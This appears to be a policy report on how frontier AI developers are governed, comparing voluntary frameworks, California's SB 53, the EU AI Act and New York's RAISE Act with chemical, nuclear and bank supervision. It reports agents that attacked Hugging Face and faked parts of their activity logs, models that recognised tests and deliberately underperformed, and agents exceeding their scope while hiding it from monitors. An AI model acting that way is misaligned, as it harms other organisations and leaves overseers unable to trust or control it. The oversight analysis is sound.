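Government testing of new models is also voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to new models before and after their release. Under the terms described in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the institute tests what a model can do, assesses the risks and suggests improvements, and the company decides how to respond. Anthropic had already let the British AI Safety Institute test a model before release. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

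Trump's June 2026 order asked developers more broadly to submit their advanced models for federal review, but submission was again voluntary. The September accord added no government certification. A developer that released a model without offering it for testing would apparently break no federal law. Refusing could still be risky, as the export controls on two of Anthropic's models that month suggest.

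Incident reporting is moving in a similar direction. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government of break-ins and other failures. The leaders warn that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" will "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and its leaders haven't said what would happen to a company that reported late. Developers have to guess how the government would react, which may make them cautious but gives them no standard to meet. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

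### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

AI developers' record covers barely three years. Two older industries governed themselves for much longer after a disaster, with different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade the association required no independent inspection, and it didn't expel members for failing to follow the codes.

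Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. After the programme began, its members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

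Members might have improved slowly for other reasons, such as older plants. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership was associated with fewer accidents at chemical plants. The two findings are compatible, because a code without penalties may work best where members already want to avoid the harm. An explosion damages the company's own factory, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. AI developers suffer some of the harm when their agents attack another company, through embarrassment and lost customers, but they would suffer only a small fraction of the harm from a pandemic.

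The nuclear industry did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but utility chief executives learned at annual meetings how their grades compared. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because every operator believed that one more accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry.

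That shared fear wasn't always enough. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, and the company did little. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence rested heavily on the commission. Utilities knew that if they dismissed their peers' advice, the commission might step in and could close their reactors.

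Most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing business. AI developers compete intensely and guard their methods, as the disputes over redactions at Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate. They do share some of the nuclear industry's fear that a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. METR's team at Anthropic can criticise the company from the inside, much as INPO's inspectors criticised Philadelphia Electric, but no American regulator yet has the equivalent of the commission's power to close a plant.

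## Have the first binding AI laws changed what developers do?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. The EU's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

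This short record is the most direct evidence on whether binding laws change how AI developers manage risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have written new documents for these laws, which readers can compare with the companies' voluntary ones. The break-ins of 2026 also showed which incidents a company must report.

### What the laws require

Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice fills in the details of the Act's briefly stated duties. Developers can sign and follow the code, or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,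 Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk appetite | The company sets and publishes its own thresholds | The company sets measurable risk tiers and justifies the remaining risk | The company writes and publishes its own safety protocols |
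| Reporting | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Reports on each model to the Commission; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Controls | Governance of the company's choice; protection for whistleblowers | Separate roles for taking, monitoring and checking risk; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Similar to California's |
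| Enforcer | Attorney General, through the courts | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General, with a new office to assess developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 supplies only part of a risk appetite because it doesn't limit how likely a catastrophe may be. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An analysis for the California State Assembly explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer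 can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU code is more demanding. Signatories still choose how much risk to accept, but they must add a safety margin to their risk tiers and explain to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable.

The code departs most from voluntary practice in its rules on controls. These rules resemble the three lines of defence in banking, and the code mentions a head of internal audit as someone who might check that the controls work. Most of the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored gave internal audit no role, so this is a new demand on many developers.

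SB 53 is vague about internal governance but specific about whistleblowers. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so it would do little for the OpenAI employees who believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with evaluators.

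New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish an annual report.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, does not require them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53.

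Two other California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models. Neither would have required developers to hire an auditor.

### Less access than a bank examiner has

None of these laws appears to give an authority the standing access a bank examiner has. New York's office may come to resemble a supervisor, but Hochul did not mention on-site examinations when she outlined the law.

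Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and he has to sue to get it. The law doesn't give either of them the right to inspect a developer's offices or test its models.

The EU's AI Office has more power. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office can interview a company's staff during an investigation. The Commission can also cut off a developer's access to the European market. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the office's own testing as a step it may take when a company's documents are insufficient, which makes the testing closer to an investigation than to a yearly examination.

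The AI Office is also small. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts its staff at about 125, who also have to enforce other parts of the Act. The office needed months to get access to Anthropic's model Mythos because of US export controls, and an EU official admitted this could happen again.

The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which the company would earn in about ten minutes. Even if California counted ten violations, the fines would total less than two hours' revenue. SB 53 can influence a company of that size mainly through bad publicity and the threat of a stricter law.

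### Who had no framework until the law required one?

California's SB 53 apparently led none of the leading developers to publish their first safety framework, since all of them had published one by December 2025, just before the law took effect. The legislature found in the law itself that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" this practice, but that not all of them reported consistently.

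The six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit but did not publish one are better places to look for an effect. IBM and Samsung easily exceed California's revenue threshold, but SB 53 covers them only if they train a large enough model, and neither is known to have done so. Mistral is the most promising case because it signed the EU code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. However, the code lets a company give the full framework to the AI Office and publish just a summary, and only if the public needs one. The law may therefore have led Mistral to write a framework that outsiders can't see.

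EU law may also have hurried xAI, which published its overdue final framework in August 2025. The EU's duties began to apply that month, shortly after xAI said it would sign the code's safety chapter. The timing fits that explanation, but xAI had promised a final version before then.

The same problem affects the whole before-and-after comparison, because the EU adopted its Act in 2024 and most developers wrote their voluntary frameworks knowing that a legal duty was coming.

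### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the framework the EU code requires. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
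| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Cyberattacks | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in similar words |
| AI that improves AI | A separate category; one test for "Critical" is progress at five times the 2024 speed | Part of "loss of control", with no numerical test |
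| Manipulation of people | Not a tracked category | Included, but with no tiers |
| Stop rule | Halt development at "Critical" until safeguards are adequate | No release if the remaining risk is too high; no explicit promise to halt development |
| Competitors | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | No such provision |
| Incidents | No procedure for reporting to authorities | A response plan, with reports to authorities by the legal deadlines |

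OpenAI's new definition of severe harm comes from SB 53 and sounds much stricter, but the company barely changed its descriptions of the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. So a model that could help someone kill 60 people would not necessarily trigger those safeguards any sooner than before.

OpenAI's decision to cover manipulation again is the clearest sign of a law changing a developer's framework. The company's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked a model's ability to persuade people, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, but the EU code names it as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, which is almost certainly why OpenAI put it back. But the change has had little visible effect on how OpenAI assesses its models. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work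 better than testing before it.

The new framework also adds reporting duties. OpenAI will consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, and it will review the whole framework once a year. When it accepts a risk, it will record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This record is useful because the company can later check whether those conditions have arisen. OpenAI may have done some of this before without publishing it.

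OpenAI commits to little else in the legal document. It says it estimates the probability and severity of three of the four kinds of risk, but it doesn't publish the estimates. It says it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The document assigns oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and mentions regular legal and compliance reviews, but it doesn't describe an internal audit department. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

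Most importantly, the explicit promise to stop development appears only in OpenAI's voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so a company takes less legal risk if it puts its most demanding promises in a separate document. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so OpenAI would still take a legal risk if it advertised a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework that it did not have.

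### Anthropic also kept its voluntary policy separate

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Much of it restated the company's existing practice. Like the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, it covered biological and chemical weapons. It also set out tiers for cyberattacks, which the older policy had only listed for further study. The older policy had thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and the new framework also addressed sabotage by models and loss of control over them. It explained how Anthropic would respond to safety incidents.

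Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond what the law required. That policy contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew two months later. SB 53 would not have prevented this, since a developer can change even the framework the law requires if it explains why.

The laws therefore had similar effects on the two companies' documents. Both companies covered more kinds of risk and described more procedures, but left the rules that could cost them most in the voluntary text. This may be ordinary legal caution, since lawyers will advise a company to promise less once a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit.

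### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

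OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined a high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on proxy measures.

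The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it whenever it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

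California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If he sued, the dispute over wording would matter a great deal, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework. A court might have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant and whether the company's substitute tests were good enough. An AI supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could have asked for the test results, told OpenAI how she read the rule and checked its next model.

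OpenAI published its legal framework three months later. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't specify which ones a model needs at each cyber tier, so a similar complaint would be harder to make against it. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote it this way because of the Midas Project's complaint, and the company needed a document for the EU code anyway. Still, an Attorney General who wants to enforce a company's own commitments depends on the company to write them clearly.

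### An attack that California's law didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Yet it seems like the kind of event the law was meant to bring to the state's attention.

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers an injury. Other harm counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That rule arguably covered the Hugging Face case, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI's test was designed to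 measure the agents' hacking skills. California's officials nevertheless concluded that the company had no duty to report.

Outsiders learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. A supervisor with a right to see records would not have had to accept such terms. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so, but the vetoed bill's compulsory audits would at least have given an outsider regular access before anything went wrong.

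Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Cal OES must publish a yearly summary starting in 2027, but Johnson (2025) notes on the news site CalMatters that the summary won't identify the models involved. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

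In the EU, by contrast, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had signed the code, which requires them to report serious incidents. This is some of the best evidence that a legal duty gets information to an authority, because the same companies faced two laws over the same events, and only the broader duty seems to have applied. But the Commission was about to gain the power to fine the companies, and they might have told it even without a law, since the news was going to come out anyway.

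The attack also led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, to call for California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could lead to a break-in to another organisation's systems. Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When incidents lead companies to tighten their controls and legislators to tighten the law in the same months, later improvements can't be credited to the law alone.

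*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the best defence of California's approach. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. Legislators can then write better rules. So far, the state has been poorly equipped to check what companies disclose, and the report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

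### What enforcers have done so far

In September 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of the month, served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to the industry's compliance with California's laws but doesn't mention SB 53. The subpoena shows that a state can use an Attorney General's ordinary powers to demand an AI company's records after an incident. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena isn't a finding that the company broke the law. Florida's Attorney General went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight.

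The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining its powers. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

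In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. This is a small but real effect of the law. The companies had decided how much to tell the public, but the AI Office could require them to give it more information. A Commission spokesman said that AI providers had already handed over information because of the rules, but wouldn't say what.

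The companies may dispute whether the Act applies to what happened. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If a court rejected the Commission's reading, the EU would have much the same gap as California, because the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before release.

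Neither California nor the Commission had announced a fine under these laws by the end of October. That is unsurprising for the Commission, which had held its enforcement powers for less than three months and had said it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. It also has political reasons for caution, since President Trump has threatened to retaliate for the EU's fines on American technology companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

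## Which features of bank supervision would carry over to frontier AI?

California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office mostly demand records from an AI developer after something has gone wrong. A bank supervisor is in a stronger position because she has already read the bank's files, knows its managers and can impose increasingly severe sanctions, up to the loss of its licence. She and the bank also measure most risks in money, and the bank must hold capital in case both have misjudged them.

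In his GovAI post *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces supervision to two elements, wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when no other form of regulation could achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the hardest to establish, because it depends on whether the tools that work on banks have usable counterparts at an AI company.

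| What gives bank supervision its force | Counterpart for frontier AI | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A licence that can be withdrawn | Permission to train models above a set size | Not in the US, though the EU can close its market to a developer |
| Access to confidential information | A right to see test results, activity logs and internal models | In the EU, on request; elsewhere mostly by agreement |
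| Examiners who stay with the firm | Evaluators working inside the company | At Anthropic, by invitation |
| A graded ladder of sanctions | Private findings, delayed launches, limits on use, loss of the licence | Fines exist, but few of the milder steps |
| A common measure of risk | A score for how much damage a model could do | Only as a proposal |
| Capital that absorbs losses | Compulsory insurance against catastrophe | Only as a proposal |

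### A licence, and the steps before withdrawing it

Wills proposes that legislators ban companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. GovAI had already raised the possibility of licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

A licence could apply to a model, a particular use or the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour rules that cover large developers themselves. Bank supervision works this way, since an examiner judges the whole bank rather than approving each loan. A licence needed only to release a model would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing.

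Withdrawing an AI developer's licence would be difficult. When US authorities close an insured bank, another bank often takes over its deposits within days. Customers of a closed AI developer would have to rebuild their products around a competitor's model, and someone would still have to guard the weights. An authority with no milder sanction would probably hesitate to withdraw a licence, as US bank authorities hesitated to close banks when closure was their main sanction. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, including the "living will", a bank's plan for its own orderly closure. An AI developer would plan how to shut down or retire a dangerous model, which would make the threat of withdrawal more credible.

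A supervisor would mostly use sanctions milder than revoking a licence. In Wills's account, it can start with informal guidance, then require changes or delay a launch, and revoke a licence only in extreme cases. Delay is a powerful sanction in this industry. If a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion a year, a two-week delay postpones about $385 million of revenue, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a violation. Mehta lists other controls that a supervisor could tighten gradually, including a model's access to networks and tools and the speed of its release. A limit on the number of people using a model would resemble the cap on Wells Fargo's assets.

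Wills acknowledges that discretion has drawbacks. Officials can be arbitrary or too deferential, and companies may not know how to comply. Mehta also worries that a government could use safety powers to punish a developer it dislikes or to demand secret access to its models. He suggests legal limits on the use of reported data, court review, and an expiry date after which the scheme lapses unless legislators renew it. The US government can already act harshly without any of these protections, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic.

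### Seeing what the company sees

Evaluators have already shown that deep access is practical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

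Bank examiners use much the same mix of documents, questions and interviews as these reviews. But the companies reviewed all volunteered, so the reviews don't show what a developer with something to hide would hand over. A legal right of access would matter most with such a developer. Wills also proposes letting supervisors observe internal meetings and find out how developers use their own unreleased models, which the public usually learns about late.

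Bank supervisors keep their findings secret mainly to prevent runs, and an AI developer has no depositors. An AI supervisor could therefore publish conclusions that a bank supervisor would keep private. It would still have to withhold some details, because describing weak safeguards helps attackers and describing training methods helps competitors. Wills warns that supervisors could become a target for hackers. Mehta's reporting scheme reduces that danger by leaving out model weights and user data, and supervisors could reduce it further by testing the most sensitive models at the developer's offices.

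### Six evaluators compared with a team of examiners

When Anthropic admitted METR's team in October, it compared them with resident bank examiners. The team's terms were much better than those of an OpenAI pilot that summer, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. For that pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

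| | Resident examiners at the largest US banks | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for entry | Law | Anthropic's invitation | OpenAI's invitation |
| Team | 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest groups in 2014 | Six | Two |
| Duration | Permanent, with changes of staff | Ongoing | Three weeks |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
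| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

One advantage METR has over a bank examiner is that it can publish its findings. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic in front of customers and shareholders.

Critics doubt that this is enough. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security executive says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with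 the documents.

SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which removed the company's veto over publication, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, and the list doesn't include the power to make the company act on a finding. The first two items are expertise and independence, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two as sufficient access and freedom to publish.

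Social ties are a problem for bank supervisors too. They move examiners between banks every few years, or make them wait before taking a job at a bank they supervised. METR could rotate its evaluators like this only if several developers admitted it on similar terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but the evaluators could not compare companies, as bank supervisors routinely do. Mehta argues that only a central body could notice, for example, that the same way of bypassing a safeguard had worked at two developers within weeks.

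### One score for a dangerous model

Banks measure risk in money, but AI developers have no common unit for it. Mehta proposes a substitute called Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first reflects how independently the model can act, and the second reflects how many users and systems it can reach. Both are measured relative to the highest level in the industry.

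Suppose a model took 100 units of computing power to train and scores 0.8 for independence and 0.5 for reach. Its total score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. If the developer used it only internally, its reach might be 0.01 and its total score 0.8, which would make it look almost harmless. But an internal model can escape, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any sufficiently capable model. With a minimum of 0.1, the internal model would score 8. Developers would need stronger safeguards for models with higher scores, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets.

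A second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent experts and better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers using only the public interface count as 200 hours, while 300 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 300. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

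These measures would let a supervisor compare developers, but they aren't calibrated to harm. Nobody knows whether a model scoring 40 is five times as dangerous as one scoring 8. The scale is also relative, so if every developer's models become twice as independent, the leading model still scores 1 for independence. Mehta partly makes up for this by also tracking test results across the industry and tightening requirements when capabilities rise quickly.

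Developers could also choose inputs that understate their risk, as banks do. Basel rules limit this by preventing a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard method. If the bank's models produce $60 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, it must use $72.5 billion. Mehta would similarly give developers standard tables for scoring independence and reach, with outside audits. He concedes that critics could see his measures as "estimates layered on estimates" that create false assurance, and he wants a pilot to test them before anyone relies on them.

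### A worked example: a limit on agents that exceed their authority

A developer could start with events it can count. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company is preparing an AI agent that carries out office tasks on customers' computers. Its board decides that the agent may act outside its authorised scope in at most one task per 1,000. Acting outside scope includes opening any file, account or outside system that the task didn't permit, even if nothing bad happens. The key risk indicator is the share of test tasks in which a reviewer confirms such an action.

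Before each release, the risk team gives the agent 10,000 new tasks. An agent exactly at the limit would exceed its scope about ten times, but the number would vary by chance. The team can therefore draw a conclusion only if the count is far enough above or below ten.

| Out-of-scope actions in 10,000 tasks | Conclusion | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | The rate is below the limit, with at least 95% confidence | The release can go ahead |
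| 5 to 15 | The rate could be on either side | No release; restrict the agent's tools and run more tests |
| 16 or more | The rate is above the limit, with at least 95% confidence | Cut the agent's network access within a day, tell the board and the supervisor, find the cause and test again |

An agent exactly at the limit would produce four or fewer such actions about 3 percent of the time, and 16 or more about 5 percent. At twice the limit, the team would have an 84 percent chance of seeing at least 16. A small test can miss a breach that serious: with only 3,000 tasks, the team would need to see at least seven such actions to establish a breach with the same confidence, and would have a 39 percent chance of seeing that many at twice the limit.

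The supervisor would also need to see every test. If an agent is exactly at the limit and the company tests it ten times, the chance of at least one passing result is about one in four (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A company that reported only that result would appear to be complying, but an examiner with access to the logs would find the other nine.

Bank supervisors already test value-at-risk (VaR) models against actual losses. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank whose losses exceed its 99 percent VaR on five or more of 250 trading days can face a higher capital requirement. If that happens on ten or more days, supervisors presume the model is faulty.

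#### What zero failures can prove

The company would want a much stricter limit on serious events, such as breaking into another organisation's systems. Suppose none occurs in the 10,000 tasks. If the true chance of a break-in is *p* per task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one at which a clean result would still occur 5 percent of the time:

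(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a break-in, the company can conclude only that the break-in rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 300 break-ins a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't establish that.

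Testing is not a practical way to show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. To show that the chance is below one in a billion per task, the company would need about three billion tests without a catastrophe, which would take more than eight years at a million a day. Even that limit would be too loose, because at a million tasks a day there could still be a catastrophe every 1,000 days on average.

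The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Mehta cites research in which advanced models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't help. Records of actual use are better evidence, which is another reason to give supervisors access to them.

Engineers often deal with rare disasters by testing each step that leads to one. Suppose a company's AI agent exceeds its scope once in 1,000 tasks, a monitoring system misses one such action in 100, and one missed action in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per task, and the company could test the first two steps with a few thousand trials. But an agent that deliberately exceeds its scope may also hide what it is doing. If the monitor misses half of those actions,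 the chance rises to one in 20 million, fifty times as high. The supervisor would therefore need to ask whether the safeguards can fail together, which can't be learned from any single test result.

### Capital for losses that nobody can measure

Banks hold capital partly because their risk estimates can be wrong. The nearest counterpart for AI companies is insurance, which would also give outside insurers a financial reason to inspect them.

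Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more damage than it can pay for, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent that damage. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a safeguard costing $150 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it at most $100 million a year, less than it costs. If the law required $200 billion of insurance and the insurer cut the premium in line with the lower risk, the developer would save another $200 million a year, enough to make the safeguard worth buying.

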